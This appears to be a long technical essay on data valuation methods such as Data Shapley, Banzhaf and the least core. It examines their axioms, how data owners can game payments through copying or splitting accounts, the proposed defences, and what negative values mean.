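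Efficiency also requires the entire gain to be divided among the players. In Ghorbani and Zou's game, the developer, who supplies the algorithm and the computers, is not a player. Suppose the developer joins the clinics' game as a third player, and no coalition achieves anything without the developer. The Shapley values are then about 13.7 for the developer, 8.7 for A and 3.7 for B. The clinics' joint share drops from all of the gain to less than half, even though all four axioms hold in both games. The choice of players can therefore matter more to a data owner than the choice between Shapley and an alternative method.

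The null player axiom rules out payment for taking part. A patient whose record never changes the model's score gets nothing, even after sitting through the same examination as everyone else. Medical studies often pay volunteers a flat fee whatever their data show, and many people would find that fairer. One can defend the axiom as a rule for rewarding results, but people might want to reward other things too.

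### Does linearity protect anyone?

Ghorbani and Zou argue that values should add up across test examples. Yan and Procaccia reply that one can define a single game from the start, with accuracy on the whole test set as the utility. There are then no separate values to add up, so the axiom is not needed.

This works if everyone agrees on one test set and one task, but not when the same data serve several tasks or buyers. In the earlier two-task example, whoever kept the accounts under the egalitarian least core could move three points from clinic A to clinic B just by merging two ledgers. Linearity prevents this, which gives owners a reason to want it, but it does little to settle what either clinic deserves.

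Additivity was controversial long before anyone applied it to data. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports that game theorists have called it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", and cites Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 textbook for both phrases. The sum of two games often has no clear meaning. People who negotiate two deals at once may settle on different terms than if they had negotiated them separately. Additivity is easier to justify for test examples, because a model's accuracy is an average over them. But Ghorbani and Zou's argument does not apply to a score such as F1, which is not a sum over test examples.

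One can also justify the Shapley value without additivity. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, consider its moral appeal weaker than that of the other axioms and replace it with two protections against manipulation:

- A group cannot gain by lowering its own utility while every other coalition's utility stays the same.
- A group cannot gain by shifting credit among its own members, provided that its total and the marginal contributions of outsiders stay the same.

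Together with efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom, these two conditions single out the Shapley value for any number of players other than two. Data owners have reason to want both conditions. For instance, a company with several datasets shouldn't earn more by moving records between them.

The second protection fails, however, if the shift affects what outsiders add. In an example from Basteck and Huettner, the managers of email and search advertising reassign 12 points of credit and thereby lower the marginal contribution of display advertising, which raises the two managers' joint Shapley value by 2. Moving records between datasets will often have the same side effect if an outsider's data overlap with the moved records.

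### When equal data deserve unequal pay

In Dubey's argument, the users of a facility split its amount equally because nothing about the facility distinguishes one user from another. A market operator, however, can know more about who the participants are. *Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (Zheng, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a data packager who copies the creators' whole dataset and adds the copies to the training set. Each copy has the same marginal contributions as its original, so by symmetry the packager receives half of the total value without adding any information.

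Their alternative, asymmetric Data Shapley, keeps the other three axioms and replaces symmetry. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Sort the players into ordered classes, such as original data first and derived data second.
2. Keep only the orders of arrival in which every member of an earlier class comes before every member of a later one.
3. Average each player's marginal contribution over those orders, with equal weight on each.

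Each class then receives what it adds to the classes before it. A packager who only copies data gets nothing if the copies don't improve the model, and one who makes useful changes gets the value of the improvement.

*Rethinking Data Value* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends Asymmetric Data Shapley to services such as checking labels. Suppose a dataset adds 20 points and an audit of its labels raises the gain to 26. The Shapley value requires a utility for the audit without any data, though no such audit happens in practice. Setting that utility to zero gives the data 23 points and the audit 3. Asymmetric Data Shapley doesn't require that utility, and it gives the data 20 points and the audit 6.

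They also consider two owners with identical data, whose datasets enter at successive stages of training. The first dataset adds 5 units and the second adds 1. If the second would also have added 5 to the untrained model, the Shapley value pays each owner 3, while the asymmetric version pays 5 and 1. Unequal pay is much less convincing here than in the case of the packager, because the second owner copied nothing and only came later in the developer's schedule. Order seems a good reason for unequal pay when one dataset was derived from another, but a poor one when it reflects somebody else's convenience. In Zheng and colleagues' 2025 framework, the market fixes the order from production records before anyone sees the resulting values. That makes favouritism harder, but an arbitrary schedule can still determine the payments.

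The asymmetric rule can also hurt the creators it is meant to protect. Suppose that medical scans are useless to a classifier until a firm labels them, and that the labelled scans add 20 points. If the scans are in the earlier class, the firm gets 20 and the patients get 0. The 2024 paper's replacement for symmetry requires this outcome, because when two players contribute only in combination, the one in the earlier class gets nothing. The ordinary Shapley value would give the patients and the firm 10 each, which seems closer to what most people would call fair.

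*Priority-Aware Shapley Value* allows more flexible rules about which players must come before which others, and also gives each player a weight to reflect factors such as trust, cost or legal risk. A player with a higher weight is more likely to arrive late, when more of the other data are already present. If clinic A has three times B's weight and neither has to come first, A arrives second three times out of four and its value falls from 18 to 17.

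Using these weights as penalties would be a mistake, and the paper notes that a higher weight doesn't directly lower a player's payoff. When two owners' data work only in combination, whichever owner arrives later gets all the credit. Tripling one owner's weight then raises that owner's share from 1/2 to 3/4, so a market that gave legally risky data a high weight could reward it. A safer use is priority sweeping, the paper's term for varying one player's weight and checking how much that player's credit changes.

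Shapley considered unequal weights from the start, in his 1953 doctoral thesis, and *A Note on the Shapley Value* (1968) suggested interpreting them as slowness to reach a decision. The axioms take the weights as given, so someone still has to argue for them on moral or legal grounds.

### Owners can leave, but examples cannot

Yan and Procaccia describe the core as a form of group fairness, because every group receives at least what it could achieve alone. This matters in practice when the players are data owners, since three hospitals that could earn more by pooling their records elsewhere have a reason to leave. Training examples can't leave, so a developer who already holds the full dataset has no departures to prevent. When the players are single examples, the least core may still produce useful scores, but stability is not a reason to prefer them.

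Even among owners, stability reflects bargaining power at least as much as what players deserve. If the developer is a player in the clinics' game, the stable divisions include one in which the developer keeps all 26 points, since the clinics achieve nothing without a developer. The egalitarian core gives a more even division, with 10 points for the developer, 10 for A and 6 for B. Stability also assumes that a coalition's utility is what its members could earn elsewhere, and a validation score is at best a rough proxy for that. Owners can license the same records to two developers, so joining one pool need not mean giving up another.

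Yan and Procaccia also offer behavioural evidence. They cite Williams (1988) for the claim that the Shapley value has "weaker empirical support" than the core, which studies have found to predict how people divide payments in market settings. They take this to suggest that people regard the core as fair. But people often accept terms they consider unfair because they have no better offer. The core may predict these divisions only because it reflects who had alternatives, so this evidence supports it better as a forecast than as a moral standard.

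Basteck and Huettner contrast the Shapley value, which guards against groups that manipulate credit within a game, with the nucleolus and other rules that select from the core, which guard against groups that break away. Protection against breakaway groups matters more in a market where data owners can easily withdraw.

### Costs, consent and truthful prices

Two owners whose records have the same effect on accuracy get the same Shapley value, even if one spent a year collecting records and the other never asked patients for consent. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that their framework doesn't capture privacy or people's personal association with their data, and that some settings may call for other properties. *Counterfactual Explanation of Shapley Value in Data Coalitions* (Si and Pei, 2025) lists further requirements that data markets impose, including truthfulness and privacy.

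Valuing data can itself threaten privacy. *Private Data Valuation and Fair Payment in Data Marketplaces* (2022) points out that calculating Shapley values requires access to the original data, so owners may have to reveal their records before learning how much they will earn. The paper's prototype avoids this with secure multiparty computation, which lets several parties compute a result without showing each other their inputs.

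Costs are harder to handle because often only the owner knows them. Fan, Rotello and Karimireddy (2025), in *From Fairness to Truthfulness*, model a market in which sellers report their cost of sharing data. The operator then chooses how much data to take from each to maximise the buyers' gain minus the reported costs. If payments follow leave-one-out or Shapley values, sellers can profit by misreporting. In a simulation with one buyer and three sellers, a seller with a true cost of 5 did best by reporting 9 under leave-one-out and 8 under the Shapley value.

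Fan and colleagues propose a payment rule from auction theory, due to Roger Myerson. Let f(u) be the amount of data that the operator would take from a seller who reports a cost of u per unit. This amount never rises as u rises. A seller who reports r receives

P(r) = r · f(r) + ∫ f(u) du, with the integral running from r to infinity.

If the true cost is c, the seller's profit is P(r) − c · f(r). Its derivative with respect to r is (r − c) · f′(r), because the other terms cancel. Since f′ is never positive, profit never falls as r increases to c and never rises as r increases past c, so reporting the true cost is optimal. For example, suppose the operator takes one unit at any reported cost up to 8 and nothing above that. Under the rule, the operator pays 8 for every report up to 8, so a seller with a cost of 5 gains nothing by exaggerating.

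Fan and colleagues prove that no other truthful rule pays less while ensuring that sellers never lose by taking part. These payments need not add up to the utility of the full dataset, and two owners with identical data can receive different amounts if their costs differ. Truthful pricing therefore conflicts with efficiency and symmetry as Data Shapley defines them. Fan and colleagues also show that if buyers have private information about how much they benefit, no mechanism can always achieve the best overall outcome while keeping everyone truthful, leaving nobody worse off and avoiding a deficit.

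### The case for an explicit rule

The best defence of the axioms, to my knowledge of the arguments on both sides, is procedural.

An owner who objects to a payment under a published rule can say which axiom is at fault and what should replace it. Zheng and colleagues did this with symmetry, and anyone can examine how their replacement affects the patients in the scan example. When a company sets a price in private, contributors have no comparable rule to dispute.

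Published axioms also let people check the arithmetic. *ZK-Value* (2026) describes a system that lets outsiders verify Shapley-type data values with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation is correct without revealing the data behind it. Linearity is useful in practice here because it lets the system value the data separately for each validation example and then average the results. Si and Pei work on explaining why one owner's value is higher than another's, which can't be learned from the values alone.

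This defence holds only to the extent that owners can also contest the rule's inputs. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* finds that, for most data points in every dataset it tests, the Shapley payout changes significantly with the choice of utility function. An operator could apply all four axioms correctly, prove it to every contributor, and still have decided much of the split in advance by choosing how to score the model.

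## What do the methods do with duplicated data?

Contributors, like operators, can influence the values, because they decide how many copies of their data to submit and under how many names. Suppose two owners hold identical data. Training a model on either copy adds 1 unit of utility, and the other copy then adds nothing, so each owner has a Shapley value of 1/2. One of them then opens k extra accounts and submits the same data from each.

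The game now has k + 2 players, and only the first to arrive adds value. Each player is equally likely to come first, so each has a Shapley value of 1/(k + 2), and the copier receives (k + 1)/(k + 2) in total. One extra copy raises the copier's total from 1/2 to 2/3, and a second raises it to 3/4. *Towards Replication-Robust Analytics Markets* (Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson, 2023) gives the same example for two sellers in a market for forecasting data. The table shows the copier's total under each rule.

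| Rule | No copies | One copy | Two copies | Many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | approaches 1 |
| Least core | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | approaches 1 |
| Beta(16,1) | 0.94 | 1.78 | 2.53 | approaches 16 |
| Data Banzhaf | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 | approaches 0 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two rows agree because efficiency and symmetry determine the split. The accounts are interchangeable, so they must receive equal shares of the 1 unit. Dropping linearity, as the least core does, therefore doesn't help.

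Under Data Banzhaf, an account adds value only to the empty coalition, which is one of the 2^(k+1) coalitions it could join. The copier's total is therefore (k + 1)/2^(k+1), which the first copy leaves unchanged and later copies reduce. Leave-one-out gives both owners zero from the start, as with the duplicated half of the translation corpus. Beta(16,1) does worst because its weight on the empty coalition barely falls as accounts join, so the first copy almost doubles the copier's total. The emphasis on small coalitions helped Kwon and Zou find wrong labels, but it would be a poor basis for paying anonymous contributors.

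Under Data Banzhaf, copying doesn't raise the copier's total value in the table, but it lowers the honest owner's value from 1/2 to 1/4 with the first copy and to 1/8 with the second. Falconer and colleagues worry about "spiteful" sellers, who would give up some revenue to reduce a rival's. Here the first copy halves the rival's value without reducing the copier's total.

If a market rescales the Banzhaf values to add up to 1, the copier's share is 2/3 with one copy and 3/4 with two, as under Data Shapley, because all accounts still have equal values. Burnat and Davidson (2026) likewise warn in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* that results for raw Banzhaf values may not hold for rescaled ones.

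### When copying pays

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study copying in all submodular games, which have diminishing returns in the sense that a player never adds more to a coalition than to a smaller coalition inside it. The paper also assumes that a copy adds nothing once the original or another copy is present.

Let z(c) be the average amount that player i adds to coalitions of c other players. With diminishing returns, z(c) never rises as c grows. Grouped by coalition size, the semivalue formula becomes

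φᵢ = Σ α₀(c) · z(c), with c running from 0 to n − 1,

where the weights α₀(c) add up to 1. After player i makes k copies, each copy contributes only when none of the others is present. The copier's total is therefore a weighted sum of the same averages, with new weights

αₖ(c) = (k + 1) · C(n−1, c) · p(c).

Here p(c) is the semivalue's weight on a single coalition of c members in the enlarged game of n + k players. Han and colleagues prove that copying never pays in any such game if and only if

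αₖ(0) + … + αₖ(m) ≤ α₀(0) + … + α₀(m)

for every number of copies k and every size m from 0 to n − 1. In other words, copying must not increase the total weight on coalitions up to any given size, since a player adds most to small coalitions.

The Shapley value fails this test because it averages contributions over random orders of arrival. The copier's total is the average of what the first copy to arrive adds. With more copies, the first one tends to arrive earlier, when there is less competing data. Suppose a player in a three-player game adds 3 to the empty coalition, 2 to either other player alone, and 1 to both together. The Shapley value weights these contributions by 1/3 each, which gives the player a value of 2. One copy changes the weights to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the total rises to 7/3. Further copies bring the total closer to 3, the player's value alone, but each raises it by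 less than the last.

The Banzhaf weights in this game are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. They stay the same after one copy, so the total stays at 2. A second copy reduces the total to 1.5. Leave-one-out also passes the test, because one copy reduces its payment to zero.

Han and colleagues checked these results in simulated data markets, using one dataset on forest cover and two image collections. Each market began with three to five honest owners and one copier, and the utility was the accuracy of a neural network trained on the pooled data. The copier's share grew under the Shapley value in every market. Average contributions also fell as coalitions got larger, which the theory requires.

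They plot the copier's share of all payments and say that this preserves the trend of the raw values, but it doesn't always. In the game with two identical owners, the copier's raw Banzhaf value never rises, but its share rises with every copy.

They also construct a "Robust Shapley value" that reduces the weight on each small coalition to that of a mid-sized one. If one of two identical owners copies their data once, the copier's total falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The honest owner's value also falls, from 1/2 to 1/6, and half of the money is not paid out. The rule deters copying by giving up efficiency, as Data Banzhaf does.

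### Copying someone else's data

A copier who never had any data of their own has nothing to lose by copying. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) call such people "pure infringers" in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* and point out that Banzhaf values and leave-one-out don't protect against them.

Suppose the copied data are worth 1. Data Banzhaf gives 1/2 to the creator and 1/2 to the infringer, who contributed nothing. The same equal split lets a data packager profit under Data Shapley. The Banzhaf total is unchanged, as 2-efficiency requires. Leave-one-out gives the infringer nothing, but it also reduces the creator's value from 1 to 0.

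Asymmetric Data Shapley protects the creator here, but it needs a trustworthy record of which data came first, and an anonymous market may not have one. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, a packager could also take value from the creators under ordinary Data Shapley by adding augmented versions of their data instead of exact copies.

Falconer and colleagues change the utility function instead. The players in their market are features, such as measurements that help to forecast wind power. To score a coalition, the market averages the model's error over possible values of the missing features. In earlier markets, these values had to be consistent with the features present, so a copy could stand in for a missing original. Falconer and colleagues treat the present features as if someone had set them from outside, so a copy can no longer do this. They prove that sellers then gain nothing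 by copying, and design the market to withstand spiteful sellers too.

They also describe the drawbacks of earlier remedies. One penalises similar features but leaves some revenue unallocated, and another requires every seller to bring their own prediction problem. The method they propose avoids both, but Lee and colleagues note that the kind of utility function it uses isn't always available.

### Splitting without copying

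An owner can also gain by splitting a dataset between several accounts. A search for duplicates does not detect this, because no example appears twice.

Burnat and Davidson give an example with two owners, A and B, whose data are worth 1 together and nothing apart. Each has a Shapley value of 1/2. A then splits its data between two accounts, and both parts are necessary. Each of the three accounts now gets 1/3, so A's total rises to 2/3.

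These numbers match those in the copying example, where the data are identical and the first account to arrive gets all the credit, so copying raises the chance of being first. Here the data are complementary and the last account gets all the credit, so splitting raises the chance of being last.

More generally, if n owners are all essential and one splits into k accounts, that owner's share rises from 1/n to k/(n + k − 1). In a large market, this is almost a k-fold increase.

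The other semivalues respond differently to A's split:

- Data Banzhaf gives A a total of 1/2 before and after. A split into three would reduce it to 3/8.
- Leave-one-out gives A 1 before the split and 2 after it, because removing any account destroys all the value.
- Beta(16,1) gives A about 0.06 before and 0.01 after.

Leave-one-out resists copying in the first example but rewards splitting in this one, and Beta(16,1) does the reverse. A market operator who doesn't know whether the data overlap or complement each other can't tell which method is safer.

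Burnat and Davidson use the example to prove that no payment rule can both give every account its exact Shapley value in every reported game and ensure that no owner gains by using false names. This holds even if utilities are only 0 or 1 and adding data never lowers utility. The example also applies to any other rule that satisfies efficiency and symmetry, including the egalitarian least core, because such a rule must pay each of the three accounts 1/3.

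The theorem assumes that opening accounts is free. In the two-owner example, the first extra account gains A 1/6 of the total value, and each further account gains less, so a fee above 1/6 of the total value for each account would make splitting unprofitable. With ten essential owners, the fee would have to exceed about 8% of the total value. Such a fee might deter fraud, but it would also keep out small contributors who have only one honest account to open. The market could avoid this by waiving the fee for each owner's first account, but it would need some way to check identity, because owners could otherwise claim that every account was their first.

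### Shell companies and the faithful group value

Splitting can raise an owner's total even when the data are ordinary and have diminishing returns. Lee and colleagues call this a shell company attack. They prove that it raises the owner's expected total if the examples all come from the same distribution and the expected utility satisfies a condition called prudence. Roughly, prudence means that the gain from each added example shrinks by less and less as the dataset grows. Learning curves that level off gradually often have this shape.

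For example, suppose that one, two, three and four batches of data raise accuracy by 8, 12, 14 and 15 points. If two owners hold two batches each, both have a Shapley value of 7.5. If the first owner registers each batch under a separate account, the other owner adds 12 points when arriving first, 6 when second and 3 when third, an average of 7, so the first owner's total rises to 8. If the other owner also splits, both return to 7.5, and the market has twice as many accounts to value as it did originally.

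Lee and colleagues remove this incentive with the Faithful Group Shapley Value, which treats individual examples as the players and gives each group the sum of its members' Data Shapley values. In the batch example, each batch is worth 3.75, so each owner gets 7.5 however they register the data. Lee and colleagues add a fifth axiom, faithfulness, to group versions of the usual four. It requires that a group's value not depend on how other people divide their data into groups. They prove that their rule is the only one that satisfies all five.

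They tested the rule on royalties for generated images. They fine-tuned the image generator Stable Diffusion on 30 logo images from each of four brands, then split the Google and Sprite images into groups of 20 and 10. Under the usual approach, where each group is one player, the split raised the two brands' royalties considerably. Google and Sprite even received higher shares than Vodafone for generated Vodafone logos. The faithful version kept the shares stable.

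The faithful value in effect pays everyone as if they had already split their data as finely as possible. This makes further splitting pointless, but it favours owners with many examples when the data are complementary. If one owner has 900 examples, another has 100, and the model needs all 1,000, the payments are 0.9 and 0.1. Treating each owner as one player would give them 0.5 each. It isn't obvious which is fairer, since either owner can block the project.

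The rule also requires utilities for sets of examples too small to train a large model usefully. Lee and colleagues pad these sets to a minimum size with uninformative data, such as examples with shuffled labels.

The faithful value doesn't prevent copying. If each of the two identical owners holds one example, the faithful value equals the ordinary Shapley value, and a copy still raises the copier's total to 2/3. Lee and colleagues suggest removing duplicates beforehand, but they consider it an open problem to find a defence against both copying and shell companies that works for any utility function.

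### Valuing clusters instead of accounts

Burnat and Davidson's own remedy works on the copies directly. Their quotient semivalues work as follows:

1. Link pieces of data that appear to be the same, using evidence such as matching files, similar embeddings (numerical summaries of content) or shared source records.
2. Treat each set of linked pieces as a cluster.
3. Replace each cluster with a standard version, for instance by keeping one copy of each duplicate.
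4. Compute Shapley, Banzhaf or Beta Shapley values with the clusters as players.
5. Divide each cluster's value among the accounts that contributed to it.

They prove that an owner gains nothing by using false names if doing so leaves the clusters and their standard versions unchanged and the final step still gives that owner the same total share of every cluster.

The second condition is hard to meet. In the example with two identical owners, all copies belong to one cluster worth 1. If the market divides this value equally among accounts, a copier with two accounts gets 2/3, as before. Preventing this would require identifying accounts controlled by the same person. Identical submissions aren't enough to do that, because two independent owners with the same data would also submit the same thing.

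The experiments show how much depends on this evidence. Burnat and Davidson simulated a market with eight owners, each with 60 examples. They divided an owner's total payment after a manipulation by what the owner would have received by being honest, so a result above 1 means that the owner gained from the manipulation.

| Manipulation | Shapley over accounts | Banzhaf over accounts | Quotient Shapley, using similarity or source records | Quotient Shapley, owners known |
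|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies spread across accounts | 1.74 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Split into three accounts, no copies | 1.60 | 0.93 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Clustering removes the gain from copying, but similarity and source records don't prevent an owner from gaining by splitting data among several identities without copying it. Preventing that requires knowing who owns the data, and this information could come from identity checks, linked accounts or licences. The Banzhaf figures are raw values, so they don't guarantee the same protection once a market rescales its payments.

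Clustering can also merge data from honest owners by mistake. When Burnat and Davidson set a loose similarity threshold of 0.85, the gain from splitting rose from 1.60 to 1.84. When they introduced errors that merged 40% of the pairs under consideration, and gave equal shares within each cluster, manipulation multiplied the attacker's payment by 2.46. Dividing by the number of distinct examples instead of the number of accounts reduced this effect by more than half.

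The right threshold varies by domain. On the CIFAR-10 images, thresholds of 0.90 and above worked. On news articles, thresholds up to 0.90 worked, but at 0.95 the defence missed the near-copies and the gain returned to about 1.78. Burnat and Davidson estimate a safe range in advance from the similarity of the available data. They predicted a range of 0.78 to 1.00 for another image dataset, which they had not used to develop this check, and the defence failed at 0.75 and worked from 0.80 upwards. This is encouraging, but the simulated near-copies were made with only small random changes to the embeddings, and a copier could choose more effective changes.

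All these results concern payments. If the developer trains the final model on the raw submissions, the duplicated examples can still have extra influence on it.

### Volume instead of accuracy

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Validation Free and Replication Robust Volume-based Data Valuation*, try to make copies worthless by measuring the diversity of data instead of a model's accuracy. They define the volume of a dataset as √det(XᵀX), where X is the matrix of input features with one row per example. A set of varied examples has a larger volume than a set of similar ones, and the method doesn't need a validation set.

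Repeating a row can inflate plain volume without limit. Xu and colleagues therefore divide the feature space into small cubes and replace the examples in each occupied cube with one representative, such as their average. They compute the volume of these representatives and multiply it by a bounded factor that gives slight credit for additional examples. At one setting they recommend, copying can inflate the result by at most about 10%. Wider cubes also catch copies with small random changes, but they hide real differences between examples.

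The robust volume protects against an owner who pads a single dataset with copies, but not against one who opens new accounts, because Xu and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the volume among data providers. If the copier with identical data opens a second account, the volume barely changes, but there are now three interchangeable players, so the copier again collects about 2/3 of it.

Padding a dataset with copies may also be the smaller problem. In one test on hotel reviews, copying one provider's data ten times noticeably raised that provider's value under plain volume. Shapley values based on validation loss were already robust to the copying, since the copies didn't improve the model.

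Diversity is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. Xu and colleagues prove a direct link between volume and prediction error for data with one feature. In their simulations with up to ten features, the dataset with the larger volume gave the smaller error more than half the time, which is a weak basis for payment. *OpenDataVal* (2023), a benchmark for data valuation methods, adds that volume ignores labels, so it can't show whether they are correct. A provider could submit varied images with random labels and still receive a high value.

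### Honest repetition

Much duplication is innocent, as when different hospitals see the same diseases or different websites report the same news. The rules can't distinguish these duplicates from fraudulent ones, so the contributors have to share the credit.

Suppose 20 nearly identical records describe a rare disease. Any one of them raises a model's accuracy by 10 points, and the others add nothing. If no other data overlap with them, each record has a Shapley value of 0.5. A unique record that adds only 1 point ranks above all 20. Deleting every record with a value below 0.75 would lose the full 10 points, although each deletion looks almost harmless on its own.

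The alternatives that resist copying undervalue these records even more. Each record has a leave-one-out value of zero and a Banzhaf value of about 0.00002. If ten hospitals independently contribute equivalent data worth 1 and are paid according to Data Banzhaf, each receives 1/512, and together they receive about 2% of what their data are worth. Data Banzhaf makes it unprofitable for one owner to submit the same data from several accounts, but the same property underpays honest owners whose data happen to be equivalent.

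Whether this is a flaw depends on the question. A buyer who already has nine equivalent datasets has little reason to pay for a tenth. But the low values don't mean that the content is useless. A developer who wants to know what the rare-disease records contribute should cluster all 20 and value them as one player, even when nobody is cheating.

Near-duplicates also make rankings harder to interpret. By symmetry, exact copies have equal Data Shapley values, so any difference between their estimated values comes from noise. *SCARV* (2026) examines a related problem with other scores, which are based on a model's loss on each training example or on estimates of the example's influence. The researchers repeatedly trained text models on datasets with duplicates, changing only the random seed, and compared the resulting rankings.

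When a dataset of film reviews contained artificial near-duplicates, rankings by loss had an average correlation of only 0.60 between seeds. Influence-style scores were much more stable, at 0.96. When the study used the loss scores to select 30% of the data, the selections from different runs had an overlap score of 0.42, where 1 means identical selections. Using the median loss score over five runs raised the overlap to 0.62.

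*SCARV* also proposes pooling scores within clusters of similar examples. Pooling helped most when only one or two training runs were available. With three or more, the best way of combining scores across seeds without clusters always gave more stable rankings than pooling did.

It is less clear that duplicates cause most of the instability. If they did, removing approximate duplicates before ranking should have made the rankings more stable, but the average correlation across the study's artificial tests fell from 0.79 to 0.74. Rankings could also remain stable when the clusters were random, so a stable ranking may still treat unrelated examples as copies.

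## What does a negative value mean?

A negative value means that an example lowers utility on a weighted average over coalitions, many of which leave out most of the training set. The effect of deleting only that example from the full training set depends on just one coalition, which contains all the other examples. Zero therefore does not necessarily separate helpful data from harmful data, although Ghorbani and Zou treated it that way when they deleted every skin-lesion image with a negative value.

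Suppose three patient records, a, b and c, can be used to train a yes-or-no diagnostic model, and an untrained model is right 50% of the time. A model's score is its accuracy minus that baseline, in percentage points. Training on a or b alone gives a score of 10, and training on both gives 14. Record c describes an unusual case, and training on it alone misleads the model, giving a score of −6. Training on c with either a or b gives 7, and training on all three gives 16.

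Record c therefore changes utility by −6 on its own, by −3 when it joins only a or only b, and by +2 when it joins both. A model might behave this way if it must learn typical cases before it can learn from an exception. The Shapley value of c is (−6 − 3 + 2)/3 = −7/3, and its Banzhaf value is (−6 − 3 − 3 + 2)/4 = −2.5. Yet removing c from the full dataset would lower utility by 2 points.

### What moves the sign

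The sign depends on how much each rule weights small coalitions:

| Rule | Value of c |
|---|---|
| Beta(16,1) | −5.6 |
| Data Banzhaf | −2.5 |
| Data Shapley | −2.3 |
| Beta(1,4) | +0.1 |
| Leave-one-out | +2 |

If each of the other records is present with probability t, c adds −6 + 6t + 2t² on average, which is negative until t reaches about 0.79. All of these signs are correct. Leave-one-out gives the right answer for someone who will delete only c. If b will also be deleted, keeping c does harm, because adding it to a alone lowers the score by 3 points.

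A value of zero is no easier to interpret than a negative one. *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?* constructs three-player games in which every Shapley value is zero, even though each pair of players can have any utility.

The sign of a Shapley value can also depend on the untrained model's score. Suppose the untrained model always answers "yes" and only 42% of the test patients have the disease, so it scores 42% instead of 50%. A model trained on c alone still scores 44%, which is now a gain of 2 points. The Shapley value of c becomes (2 − 3 + 2)/3, or +1/3, although no trained model has changed.

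In general, raising the untrained model's score by δ lowers every Shapley value by δ/n. The average Shapley value is also a total divided by n, so the shift can be large relative to the average even in a large dataset. If the full dataset adds 30 points, a change of 8 points in the baseline shifts every value by more than a quarter of the average, however many examples there are. Because the shift is the same for every example, it can change which values are negative but doesn't affect the ranking. For Data Banzhaf the shift is δ/2ⁿ⁻¹, which quickly approaches zero as n grows.

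This choice arises in practice in *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023). A K-nearest-neighbour classifier labels a test example from the K closest training examples, and exact Shapley values for it take little computation. The original method gives an empty training set a score of 0. Wang and Jia replace this with the accuracy of a random guess, and also correct the scores of coalitions with fewer than K examples.

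With K = 1 and two classes, the two methods differ only in the score they give the empty set, and every value is 1/(2n) lower under the new method. If the training example farthest from a test example has a different label from that test example, its value is zero under the original method and −1/(2n) under the new one.

Analysts also have to decide how to treat coalitions too small to train on. If the diagnostic model needs at least two records, and a single record counts as no training, c adds 0 on its own, 7 when it joins either a or b, and 2 when it joins both. The Shapley value of c is then +3, mostly because c gets credit for bringing coalitions up to the minimum size. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* notes that OpenDataVal's software package ignores coalitions of fewer than five examples by default, whatever the model or dataset.

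Small coalitions can also make harmful data look good. In *On the Inflation of KNN-Shapley Value*, Yang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used the original nearest-neighbour method to value 10,000 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews. Removing the 1,452 examples with negative values raised accuracy from 72.7% to 81.6%. Another 4,548 examples had positive values but came from groups whose removal also improved the classifier. Without them, accuracy rose to 89.8%.

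Yang and colleagues attribute the misidentification of harmful examples to coalitions of only a few examples. Under the original scoring rule, an example can never lower the score of a coalition with fewer than K members, so these coalitions can only push values up. Requiring a minimum coalition size reduced the share of harmful examples misidentified from 56% to 10%, averaged over nine datasets. However, they tested for harm by removing one twentieth of the full training set at a time. The original values partly measure something different from this test, and leaving out small coalitions brings them closer to measuring the effect of removal.

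### Do low values find bad data?

Uncertainty about where zero lies matters less if the values are only used to decide which examples to check first. Ghorbani and Zou tested this use by flipping labels in three datasets, each with a different type of model: 600 of 3,000 emails in a spam dataset, 100 of 1,000 flower photographs and 100 of 1,000 images of clothes. They inspected the examples from the lowest value upwards. Data Shapley needed the fewest inspections to find the errors in all three datasets. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on the flowers, but about as badly as random inspection on the other two.

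In another experiment, they added white noise to 100 of 1,000 photographs of dogs and fish. The more noise they added, the lower the average value of the noisy images was relative to the clean ones. This held over ten repetitions with different noisy images, but a difference in averages doesn't show how reliably one could pick out an individual noisy image by its value.

Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023), in *[Re] If you like Shapley, then you'll love the core*, got weaker results when they checked Yan and Procaccia's experiments on the least core. They generated 200 training points, added noise to the features of 20% of them, and counted how many of the noisy points were among the 20% with the lowest values. Choosing at random would find about a fifth of the noisy points. The least core and Data Shapley performed similarly, and each found fewer than half of them, even when the noise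 was three times the standard deviation of the original data.

The overall spread of values hardly changed as noise increased. Noisy points ranked lower, but their values did not become more extreme, so there was no clear gap at which to put a cut-off. The original experiment suggested that the least core gives clean data a growing share of the total as noise increases, but the replication found a roughly constant share. According to Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado, the original code also flipped the labels of the noisy data, which makes it hard to tell what the method detected.

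The replication's test may be too harsh, though. Its labels were drawn at random with probabilities that depended on the features, and by my calculation about one in ten went against the more likely label. About 16 of the 160 "clean" points were therefore misleading too. A good method should also give these points low values, so fewer of the lowest-ranked points would be noisy ones. Noise in the features may also do little damage if the label still fits. In a separate test with flipped labels on spam emails, Data Shapley's detection rate was around 50% higher than the least core's.

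The evidence is therefore fairly good for using low values to decide which labels a person should check, but much weaker for automatically deleting every example with a negative value.

### Unusual data or bad data?

Ghorbani and Zou also valued whole sources of data. They treated each of 22 UK Biobank health centres as a player and used the centres' records to predict colon cancer. Nottingham had a noticeably negative value. They suggest that its patients differ from the general population. Age was the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the full dataset, but in Nottingham the ages of healthy and diagnosed patients did not differ significantly.

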